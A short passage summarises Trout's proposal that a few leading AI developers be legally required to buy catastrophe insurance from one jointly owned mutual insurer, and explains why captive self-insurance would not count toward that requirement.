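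Trout's case is strongest for catastrophes that harm people outside the market, where companies tend to be overconfident and could never pay the full cost. Trout recommends a law requiring a few leading AI developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they jointly own. No rival could undercut this insurer's requirements, but the insurer would also have less pressure to keep them useful. Developers could not use a captive insurer to meet the requirement, because they would still be insuring themselves. Trout considers this arrangement unlikely without government action, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported interest in captives suggests that the market is moving toward self-insurance instead.
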